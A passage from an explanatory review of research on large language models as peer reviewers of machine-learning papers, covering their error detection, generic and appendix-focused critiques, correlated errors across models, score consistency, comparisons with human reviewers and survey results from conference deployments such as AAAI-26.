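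If the converter drops a square root, the second call receives the same wrong formula as the first. A second copy of the paper in another format, which GPT-5 had at AAAI-26, could reveal the error.

Running code is a stronger check where it applies. In the audit, Claude Code had a lower false-positive rate with the long instructions than with the one-sentence prompt, possibly because the long instructions led it to write and run scripts. The same instructions raised the rate for all three models when they were used in a single call. Skepthical, which always runs its checks, had a rate of 4.0%, but its own module had judged the mathematics flags, which could have biased the result in its favour. Code can show that a column adds up correctly or that two formulas are equivalent, but it is much less useful for checking a complaint that the baselines are weak.

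Kim and colleagues required their AI reviewers to support every criticism with quotations from the paper, its code or outside sources, and to comment on each quotation. Even so, 14% to 18% of the criticisms were incorrect. A program can confirm that a quotation is real, but the model may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Quotations do make mistakes easier to find, because the paper's author can go straight to the passage. Models don't always keep quotations without being told to. When Ou and colleagues asked four models to make human criticisms more specific, some of the rewritten versions lost the original line numbers and quotations.

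Quoting works least well for criticisms that something is missing, but a reviewer can still quote the place where the missing item should be. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer complained that a chemistry paper had no safeguard against a numerical failure. It quoted the sentence describing the calculation, the line of submitted code that performed it, and a warning from the software's documentation, and reported that the code crashed on a test input. This is far more convincing than "the paper does not discuss numerical stability", and the authors would know exactly what to check.

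A similar rule could cover missing experiments, though none of these studies tested one. Before reporting that LeafSort has no ablation, the reviewer would have to list every table and appendix heading and explain why none is an ablation. If the list stopped at page 15, the authors and the area chair could see that the reviewer had not received the whole paper.

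## Why do they ask for more experiments and dwell on small points?

Some critiques are correct but unhelpful. "Experiments on more datasets would strengthen the paper" is true of LeafSort, but it doesn't specify which dataset to add or which conclusion the results might change. The authors could spend weeks on the extra experiments without fixing the data leakage.

### A test for generic critiques

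You can recognise a generic critique by imagining it in the review of another paper in the field. The request for more datasets would fit a paper on machine translation unchanged, but the critique about the 100 diseased leaves would make no sense there.

In this test, it is best to remove names before pasting, because a generic critique can borrow a paper's vocabulary. Duan and Li count feedback as defective if it uses the paper's own terms but gives no direction for improving the paper. "It is unclear how sensitive LeafSort is to its hyperparameters" (the settings that researchers choose before training) sounds specific, but it would still make sense with almost any other method's name in place of "LeafSort".

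Two large studies have also tested whether reviewers' criticisms are specific to the paper under review. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared GPT-4's reviews of ICLR papers with human reviews of the same papers and of other papers chosen at random. The share of GPT-4's points that matched a human reviewer's fell from 39.2% for the same papers to 3.9% for the others. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, compared reviews that conferences and journals had received. Two reviews of the same paper shared 11% to 15% of their criticisms, depending on which model matched them, and reviews of different papers shared 1% or less.

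So reviewers, human or LLM, rarely write the same review twice. But Gusev's instructions treated two critiques as the same only if they raised the same problem with the same part of a paper, so a request to test LeafSort on more datasets might not match a request to test a translation system on more datasets. The share of critiques that would still apply if pasted into a review of another paper could be much higher than 1%.

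### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known figures on what LLM reviewers ask for come from GPT-4, which is now long out of date. In a study by Liang and colleagues, two researchers sorted the criticisms in GPT-4 and human reviews of 500 ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023 into 11 kinds. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often as the human reviewers did. The humans asked for ablations 6.71 times as often as GPT-4, and commented on novelty 10.69 times as often.

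The set-up partly explains this. GPT-4 received only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, could not see figures, and had no search tool to check novelty. However, the prompt did ask for comments on significance and novelty, so missing instructions don't explain why the model left them out. A reviewer can ask for another dataset with little understanding of the method, but to suggest a useful ablation it must know which part of the method might be responsible for the results.

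Liang and colleagues also gave 308 researchers GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. About 31% found it at least as specific as a typical peer review. Others complained that it was vague, and one said it lacked in-depth criticism of model design.

### Stock phrases

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (August 2026), Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues had three models from 2025 review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. In the ICLR reviews, they counted phrases that would suit almost any machine-learning paper, such as "hyperparameter sensitivity", "computational cost" and "comparison with more recent work". They also sorted the actions that reviewers recommended. The last two columns give percentages of those recommendations.

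| Reviewer | ICLR reviews containing each phrase | New experiments or analyses | Clarification or rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 to 37 of 50 | 52% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2 to 24 of 50 | 61% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 8 of 50 | 61% | 33% |
| Human reviewers | at most 14 of 192 | 36% | 56% |

How often stock phrases appear depends heavily on the model. All three models reviewed the same papers with the same prompt, which told them to keep only their least generic points. Llama still used its most common phrase in 37 of 50 reviews, and a judge model gave it the lowest ratings of the three. GPT-5 used its most common phrase in 16% of reviews, about twice the highest human rate of 7%, but its reviews were more than seven times as long as the human ones, so any phrase was more likely to appear.

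GPT-5's wording was better, but about 61% of its recommendations still asked for new experiments or analyses, the same share as Qwen's, compared with 36% for humans. GPT-5 also attached a recommendation to every weakness it raised, while humans did so for 69%. Human reviewers more often asked for an explanation or a rewrite, which usually takes an afternoon instead of a week of computing. Counting stock phrases doesn't capture this difference, because a request like "please add a five-seed comparison on the second benchmark" contains none.

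### What each group complains about

Another study from August 2026, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, used stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Each reviewed the same 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. A program then grouped the weaknesses that human and LLM reviewers raised into 14 themes by similarity of meaning. Human and LLM reviewers shared several of the most common themes. LLM reviewers complained more often about missing comparisons with baselines, while human reviewers complained more often that authors had not analysed the computing resources their method needs.

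So human reviewers prioritized computing cost in one study, while in the other it was a stock phrase in Llama's critiques. A critique's subject doesn't make it generic, since a reviewer can say something useful about cost by pointing out that a method needs eight times the memory of its rival.

Other studies also found that LLM reviewers concentrate on experiments and technique. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found that GPT-5-mini emphasised empirical rigour and implementation on 1,441 papers, while humans emphasised novelty and clear presentation. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model tested criticised writing quality less than humans did, by 5 to 12 percentage points. Teo and colleagues found in October 2026, three years after the GPT-4 study, that humans still criticised novelty more harshly than LLMs did.

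TreeReview, a system that breaks a review into a tree of questions, is one exception to this pattern. When Phan and colleagues tested it, it spent about 26% of its effort on formatting and clarity. The review procedure used with a model can evidently change what the model criticizes.

### Criticism from the appendix

The newest models have a different bias, towards the appendix. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, November 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 200 papers from each of four recent conferences. All the papers had appendices of at least 15 pages. A prompt of two short sentences, like one a busy reviewer might type, asked for a review in the style of the conference. Each model then received the paper and its own review and named the section that each weakness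 came from. A weakness counted as appendix-related if any of its evidence came from the appendix.

On the ICLR 2027 submissions, 62.0% of the weaknesses raised by LLM reviewers were related to the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews of ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024. Every LLM review had at least one such weakness, compared with 159 of the 800 human reviews. Human complaints became rare towards the end of an appendix, but LLM complaints continued past page 30.

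Most of these weaknesses also involved the main text. Only 14.2% of the LLM reviewers' weaknesses came from the appendix alone. The models often reported a mismatch between a statement in the main text and a detail in the appendix. In one example, an equation multiplied a term by one number, but the appendix gave the weight as 1.0 and didn't explain the difference. Ghosh and colleagues also sorted the appendix-related weaknesses by subject, and the table shows the percentage in each main category.

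| Subject of the weakness | Humans | LLM reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 35.7 | 54.0 |
| Analysis | 13.5 | 25.2 |
| Results | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Presentation | 32.2 | 2.1 |
| Core idea | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Human reviewers often objected that the authors had put essential material in the appendix, which LLM reviewers almost never did. LLM reviewers repeatedly asked for more statistical checks, such as significance tests, confidence intervals and extra seeds, which means repeating a training run with different random choices to see how much the result varies by chance. Ghosh and colleagues noticed these requests while reading the reviews but did not count them.

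One study concludes that LLM reviewers rarely engage with a paper's core contribution when criticising its appendix, but the study's figures show that human reviewers rarely do either. LLM and human reviews differ more in how much space they give the appendix.

The human and LLM reviews also covered different papers from different years, and the minimum appendix length was 10 pages for the human sample. These differences could explain part of the sevenfold gap, but hardly all of it. Less than 30% of the weaknesses GPT-5 raised came from the appendix, compared with about 60% to 70% for the GPT-6 models, which reviewed the same recent papers.

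Official ICLR reviews are moving in the same direction. The appendix-related share was 6% to 10% in reviews written from 2020 to 2024, 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. Reviewers may be copying points from LLMs, although Ghosh and colleagues say the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Failure to rank weaknesses

A long list of small points would do less harm if the review made clear which ones mattered. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) tested whether reviews do this, using four public reviewing systems in April 2026 that ran on Claude Opus, GPT-4o or both. The systems reviewed 48 papers on AI safety, half of them accepted by ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML. An LLM then extracted every criticism and judged whether the review presented it as decisive, meaning serious enough to block acceptance.

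Most systems presented 25% to 55% of their criticisms of accepted papers as decisive. The area chairs had not treated any problem in those papers as a reason to reject, and the systems read the final versions, in which authors had already fixed many of the problems. But an area chair can accept a paper with a fatal flaw, and the severity labels are partly interpretation because most of the systems don't rate their own criticisms.

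Adding small points can make a system look better on this measure. If a review presents three of its six criticisms as decisive, the rate is 50%. Adding six remarks about notation cuts the rate to 25%, although the reviewer's judgment is no better and the authors have twice as many criticisms to read.

Phan and colleagues measured how well reviewers rank flaws by checking whether critical flaws come before minor ones in the text. Humans scored 0.975 out of 1 and the LLM systems 0.967 to 0.984. These close scores are weak evidence of who ranks better, since even a review that listed two minor flaws before two critical ones would score 0.83. The order of points also doesn't show how seriously a review presents each one.

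Limiting the number of criticisms doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues allowed their AI reviewers at most five per paper, and exaggerating minor issues was still one of the three main sources of incorrect criticism. The AAAI-26 reviews also drew complaints of nitpicking.

### Possible explanations

The most obvious explanation is that models learned the habit from human reviews, many of which are public and full of requests for more experiments. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by comparing models trained with and without reviews. Imitation can't be the full explanation, because a model that only imitated human reviewers would criticize novelty and writing more than these models do, and would mostly ignore the appendix. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that training models to be thorough and specific has made the appendix an easy place for them to find flaws, but they did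 not test this either.

Some evidence suggests that prompts demanding a list of weaknesses may be a second cause. The prompt in the theme comparison told models to list weak points as comprehensively as possible. In AblationBench, models given a quota of ablations tended to fill it. Changing the prompt can also shorten the list, as the long instructions did for GPT-5.5 in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues.

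But the same prompt gives very different results with different models. When Jin replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus in two systems without changing the prompts, the number of criticisms per paper rose from about 5 to about 11. Ghosh and colleagues ruled out the software around the model as the cause of the focus on the appendix. They gave GPT-6 Astra 100 papers through the chat website, a coding agent and two kinds of direct request, and more than half of the weaknesses it reported were appendix-related every time.

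The remaining explanation is that LLM reviewers have little sense of how much work an experiment takes or which problems matter most. A human reviewer who has trained such models knows that "please add five seeds" may mean a month of computing. Ghosh and colleagues believe that LLMs weigh every line of a paper equally, which fits their data. In a paper with 10 pages of main text and 15 of appendix, the appendix makes up 60% of the pages, close to the 62.0% they measured.

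That match could be a coincidence, and none of these studies tested the idea. Researchers could move the same passage from the appendix to the main text and see whether the model criticises it more or less. To test whether the model considers how much work an experiment takes, they could tell it that the authors have time for only one more, then compare its choice with an expert's.

### When the request is right

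Some requests for statistical checks are justified. LeafSort labelled 940 of the 1,000 test photographs correctly and the standard image classifier labelled 925. That gap of 15 could be due to chance, depending on how often the two programs disagree. Suppose they disagree on 25 photographs and LeafSort is right on 20 of them. If the programs were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries. If they disagree on 115 and LeafSort is right on 65, chance would produce it about one time in five. The authors can run this test in minutes on results they already have.

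Running more seeds would be a poor use of the authors' time, because every run would use the same leaky split. The estimate would become more precise but would still be wrong. A reviewer has to notice the leakage to know that fixing the split should come before running more seeds.

Broader evidence also suggests that LLM criticism often concerns things that matter. Kim and colleagues found that scientists rated AI reviewers' correct criticisms as significant more often than those of the top-rated human reviewer, although the papers were in the natural sciences. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that a labelling model classed as essential, but only 12% of the minor ones. One researcher who tried GPT-4 in 2023 reported that it suggested a visualisation the human reviewers had not thought of, to support a claim about interpretability. Some authors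 have run new experiments after receiving AI feedback.

Criticism of appendices can also be justified. Ghosh and colleagues point out that authors are responsible for every page they submit, and that an error in a table in Appendix G is still an error. But they did not check how many of the appendix-related weaknesses were correct or useful.

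## How do they compare with human reviewers?

The AAAI-26 system found 64% of the errors in its developers' own test, and about one in six flags from Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker was wrong. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how human reviewers would have done. Human reviewers miss many errors, rarely raise the same points as each other, and often disagree about which papers to accept.

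### The human baseline

The best-known studies that test human reviewers on papers with planted errors come from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the journal *BMJ* three papers with nine major errors in each. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on reviewers at machine-learning conferences. The two experts who read LimitGen's altered papers raised the right kind of weakness in 86.0% of them, but they were reviewing for a study, and a conference reviewer with several papers and a deadline may be less careful.

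Human reviewers also make false criticisms. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), experts labelled the faulty passages in human and LLM reviews. In many of the faulty passages from human reviews, the reviewer had misunderstood the paper or raised a needless concern after overlooking something it stated.

Two reviewers of the same paper usually write about different problems. Gusev measured the overlap by dividing the number of problems two reviews share by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer of LeafSort listed seven problems, another listed six, and the only problem they shared was the reliance on accuracy, the overlap would be about 17%. The average overlap at ICLR 2026 was 12.0%. Conferences ask for several reviews partly so that each reviewer will find problems the others missed, so low overlap isn't a fault in itself.

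Disagreement over whether to accept a paper is harder to defend. NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim and colleagues recount that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). If both committees accepted 23% of papers at random, each would reject 77% of the other's choices, so the real committees were closer to random choice than to perfect agreement.

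ICLR may have been somewhat more consistent. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites estimates that a paper accepted in 2017 would have got in again 75% of the time, and one accepted in 2020 66% of the time. Individual ratings agree much less. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports that at ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

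### Scores from a single model

Human ratings are so noisy that a model can match them about as well as another human does and still not match them closely. Guo found that one human reached a correlation of 0.25 on a matched sample of papers, while twenty models ranged from 0.13 to 0.53.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) measured agreement differently, on 504 ICLR 2026 submissions. For each paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside, averaged the other reviewers' scores, and measured how close the held-out human and each model came to that average, with 1 meaning an identical score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer than the held-out humans (0.882 versus 0.835), while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) were further away.

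This measure favours cautious scorers. A reviewer who gave every paper a middling score would never be far from the average, but would not distinguish good papers from bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did distinguish them to some extent. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Eight models on one paper

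Averaging several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes, which then partly cancel out. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM reviewers make different mistakes. Up to eight models reviewed each of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families.

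A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

Extra reviewers are less useful when their errors are correlated. If *m* reviewers are equally accurate and any two of them have errors that correlate at *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) reviewers with unrelated errors. Eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, such reviewers. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. This is only an illustration, because the study used human reviewers as its unit, and their own errors correlate a little.

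Three human reviewers is close to what a conference provides, since ICLR papers in Gusev's collection have 3.5 reviews on average. So for scoring alone, a panel of eight models does slightly worse than an ordinary human panel but costs much less.

The models also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even when the researchers pooled all eight reviews. A second human reviewer would miss more, since one human review covered only 25.8% of the points in another in the study by Kim and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because that study used natural-science papers and eight reviews contain far more text than one.

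The study's main limitation is that it measures whether models agree with people, who are sometimes mistaken, rather than whether their critiques are correct. Its main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for valid points that only the models raised, as Newsroom America (2026) notes in *THE CAT ANOMALY #20*. The study is therefore stronger evidence that different models make the same mistakes than that models find fewer real flaws than people do.

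When the models discussed a paper by reading one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a further experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 5.8% of submissions when they received human reviews, and on 11.2% when they received LLM reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them agreed with the conference after reading the human reviews. This comparison favors the human reviews, because the conference based its decisions partly on them.

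Wei and colleagues then tried six remedies, including using a wider mix of models, pointing out the weaknesses the panel had missed, and telling the models not to conform. No remedy both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Models can make similar errors and still differ greatly in how strict they are. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. A strict model and a lenient one could rank the papers in the same order and overlook the same flaw, so different verdicts don't show that two models are independent.

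AI reviewers' criticisms also overlap more than those of human reviewers. In *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and found that the AI reviews were too alike, both within a paper and across papers. Kim and colleagues found that 21.0% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% between pairs of humans. The 3.1% must come from a stricter definition of a match than the 25.8% above, but the gap between humans and models is large.

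### Real reviews are becoming more alike

These experiments used models to write whole reviews, but Gusev looked for the same effect in the reviews that conferences received. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, listed the problems in each review, and a separate model call matched them across reviews. The table compares reviews from the same stage of ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027.

| Measure | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
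|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Overlap when a detector flagged neither review | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems added by the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap between reviews nearly doubled in a year, but a third review gave authors and area chairs only about 11% fewer new problems than in 2026. Roughly three-quarters of its points were still new.

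To see whether LLMs were responsible, Gusev ran MELD, a program that detects LLM-written or LLM-edited text, over all the reviews. He set the threshold to flag only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of an ICLR paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Of the 9.3-point rise between the two years, he attributes 3.7 points to a general increase that also appears in unflagged reviews, while the other 5.6 points are associated with flagged ones.

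Similar wording could make two reviews seem to share more content than they do. To test this, Gusev had a model rewrite pairs of human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their content. Polishing the language raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9, so wording explains only part of the gap. He also checked whether MELD gives high scores to people who make common criticisms. In reviews written before ChatGPT existed, those with the highest MELD scores overlapped no more than the others, apart from a negligible 0.2 points in the 2023 reviews.

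Even so, the study can't show that using an LLM caused the overlap. MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had only polished, so a flag doesn't mean an LLM found the problems. An unflagged reviewer may have taken ideas from an LLM and written them up by hand, which could explain some of the general increase. Gusev also did not check which criticisms were correct, so the overlap could have risen because LLMs helped more reviewers notice the most serious flaw in each paper.

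### Scoring both against the paper

If human reviews are incomplete and sometimes wrong, a fair comparison has to judge both human and LLM reviews against some other standard. Two benchmarks try to do this in different ways.

*CoCoReviewBench* still uses human reviews, but corrects them. It covers 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and divides the points in their reviews by type. If a paper's human reviewers raised no points of one type, it skips that type for that paper, so an LLM reviewer isn't penalised for raising one. The benchmark also uses the discussion among reviewers, authors and area chairs to remove unreliable human reviews. For example, if the LeafSort rebuttal had shown that the ablation was in the appendix, the reviewer's demand for one could be removed from the reference.

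On this test, AI reviewers remained weak on correctness and prone to making things up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better. But Phan and colleagues point out that *CoCoReviewBench* gives credit only for issues that humans raised, and scores each human review only against the other human reviews of the same paper. It therefore compares LLM reviewers with one another more fairly than it compares them with people.

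Phan and colleagues designed PRISM to score LLM and human reviewers on equal terms, using its pooled list of flaws. PRISM also measures depth, which combines how much of a review is evidence and how specific that evidence is. Suppose a review of LeafSort makes four claims and supports them with four pieces of evidence, so evidence is half of its content. If three pieces refer to the manuscript (1 point each) and one refers to other research (2 points), the evidence scores 5 of 8 possible points, or 0.625. The depth score is the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.625, which is 0.56.

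Finally, PRISM rates each comment for whether it is practical, specific, justified and polite, and whether it proposes a solution. The demo page from VinUniversity, where most of the researchers work, gives these results:

| Measure (0 to 1) | Human reviews | Best LLM system |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of analysis | 0.494 | 0.484 (CycleReviewer) |
| Share of critical flaws found | 0.343 | 0.591 (Reviewer2) |
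| Constructiveness | 0.566 | 0.634 (DeepReviewer) |

The novelty scores on that page are about 0.02 lower than in the published paper, so the other figures may have changed slightly too.

The human score of 0.343 is the closest available estimate of how well machine-learning reviewers detect serious flaws, and it is probably too low. Like any detection rate, it favours long reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, judged which flaws were valid and critical. Phan and colleagues had twenty experienced researchers check its judgments, but if it accepts routine requests for more experiments too readily, the list of flaws will favour reviewers who make them.

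No system was best on every measure, and those that matched humans on one usually fell behind on another. Reviewer2 led in finding flaws but not in depth or constructiveness. Only the human reviews had scores that differed between accepted and rejected papers, which is partly to be expected because those reviews helped decide which papers were accepted.

### Are AI reviews better than expert ones?

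King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (first posted in October 2026) makes the strongest claim for LLM reviewers. It uses 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university staff feedback on drafts before journal submission. The service pays its reviewers well, asks them to read the entire paper, and tells them to concentrate on helping the author. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

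Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search, which it used an average of 12.4 times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews on the topics relevant to each paper, and former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs. The AI reviews won on every measure by wide margins. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

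King and Worthington recognized that a model may prefer text written by another model, so they chose a judge from a different company and also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that this doesn't solve the problem, because AI models think alike. The eight-model study supports this concern, since models from different companies also made correlated errors. If Claude and GPT both overlook a certain kind of flaw, a human review that reports it may get less credit than it deserves.

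Li also objects that the editors judging the reviews did not read each paper as closely as its author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they could compare how convincing the reviews were but not how well they engaged with the science. He cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, though he admits that authors might prefer the review that asks them to do less. Authors surveyed at AAAI-26 were more favourable to AI reviews.

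The 45 scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues were stronger judges because each worked in the subfield of the papers they assessed. On a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. All three models beat the lowest-rated human on every criterion.

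The models had an advantage in that comparison because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and included more small remarks. If the combined score is the share of criticisms that pass all three tests, a GPT-5.2 review contains about 2.5 that pass, and a top-rated human review of average length contains about four.

A single AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as another human did. Roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were not raised by any human reviewer. These are the best reasons to add one AI review to a set of human ones. The case for adding a second is much weaker because the AI reviewers repeated each other so often.

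Kim and colleagues also list 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers don't share. The models lost track of long papers, exaggerated minor problems, and often misjudged methods that are normal in a particular subfield. Criticisms based on these misjudgments can look sound to people outside the subfield and to other models.

Two studies disagree about whether AI or human reviewers are more accurate. King and Worthington found far fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in human ones, while Kim and colleagues found that the models' criticisms were wrong about twice as often as those of the top-rated humans. King and Worthington used a newer model and checked each claim against the manuscript, which may partly explain the disagreement. A manuscript can show that a reviewer misquoted a number, but it often can't show whether a method is acceptable in the field.

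Results in medicine are also mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who did not know the source of each review rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above human ones on five of seven criteria.

### What carries over to machine learning

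Neither of the two main studies covers machine-learning conferences. The rapidPeer papers range from statistical analyses and mathematical models to purely qualitative research. The scientists assessed 82 papers, with 38 in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences, and 73 of the 82 appeared in *Nature Communications*.

Wei and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat one another on machine-learning papers too. The weakness with subfield conventions may be less serious in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues' audit found that models caught far more citation errors there than in astrophysics, mainly because they knew the literature better. The models may also know the field's usual methods better.

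The quality comparisons are harder to apply to conferences. RapidPeer pays its reviewers and chooses them carefully, whereas a conference has to find reviewers for tens of thousands of papers at once, so an LLM that beat rapidPeer's reviewers might beat the average conference reviewer by more. But rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, while conference reviewers have to judge whether a paper is good enough to accept. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if journals adopted them widely. Because each paper received only one AI review, their experiment could not show the effect of many reviewers having the same blind spots.

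### Reviewing the same paper again

A human reviewer rarely reviews the same manuscript twice from scratch, but a model can do so any number of times. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a test of how much a model's score changes when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), they had each model review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026 ten times under identical conditions, producing almost 14,000 reviews.

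The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for between 30% and 35%. Voss presents the result as a failure of the most basic requirement for a reviewer, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores to only about 57% of papers.

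The changes were also small. All ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. One point can still decide whether a borderline paper is accepted, and an author who dislikes a score could rerun the model until it gave a better one. But human reviewers of the same paper agree so weakly that replacing one with another is likely to change the score much more than rerunning the model.

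Consistent scores aren't necessarily informative, since a model that gave every paper a 6 would pass the Auckland test perfectly. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, rated 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts alone. Each paper's scores varied little between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.227 points. But different papers' scores were so close together that these small changes reshuffled the ranking, and the rankings from any two runs correlated at only 0.363.

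Averaging repeated runs reduces this random variation but leaves the model's bias. In a smaller test on about 230 papers, the researchers averaged up to five runs and counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. The model's agreement with the real decisions stayed at about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, no matter how many runs they averaged. Its scores were too high to separate out the rejected papers.

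An author who reruns an LLM reviewer may get nearly the same score but a different list of problems, and an important flaw may appear on only one of the lists. On SPOT, o3's four attempts together found nearly twice as many of the errors as a typical single attempt.

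## What happened when conferences used them?

Several machine-learning conferences have used LLMs to review submissions, advise authors before the deadline or comment on human reviews. Most published results are participants' opinions, but two randomised experiments also measured changes in reviews, scores and decisions. No conference appears to have published a count of the errors an LLM caught in real submissions.

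| Deployment | What the LLM did | What participants reported | What organisers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Commented on human reviews | Their view of the tool | Revisions, review length, acceptance |
| AAAI-26 | Wrote one review per paper | Ratings of AI and human reviews | Speed, cost, citations in a sample |
| ICML 2026, before submission | Gave authors feedback | Usefulness, changes they made | Number of papers, speed |
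| ICML 2026, during review | Helped some reviewers read and write | Their own LLM use and its benefits | Scores, decisions, length, area chairs' ratings |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Answers reviewers' questions | Survey answers | Area chairs' assessments (no results yet) |

### The AAAI-26 survey

Biswas and colleagues attached a questionnaire for authors and committee members to every AAAI-26 review, human or AI. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones.

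Respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria and lower on three. The table gives the differences in average rating for the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
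| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | -0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | -0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | -0.38 |

An advantage of 0.67 is two-thirds of the step from "neutral" to "agree". Respondents thought AI reviews were better at finding errors in papers but also more likely to contain errors.

In questions about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% found them not useful. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it did not. Authors were divided on whether it raised important points that the human reviews had omitted, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing.

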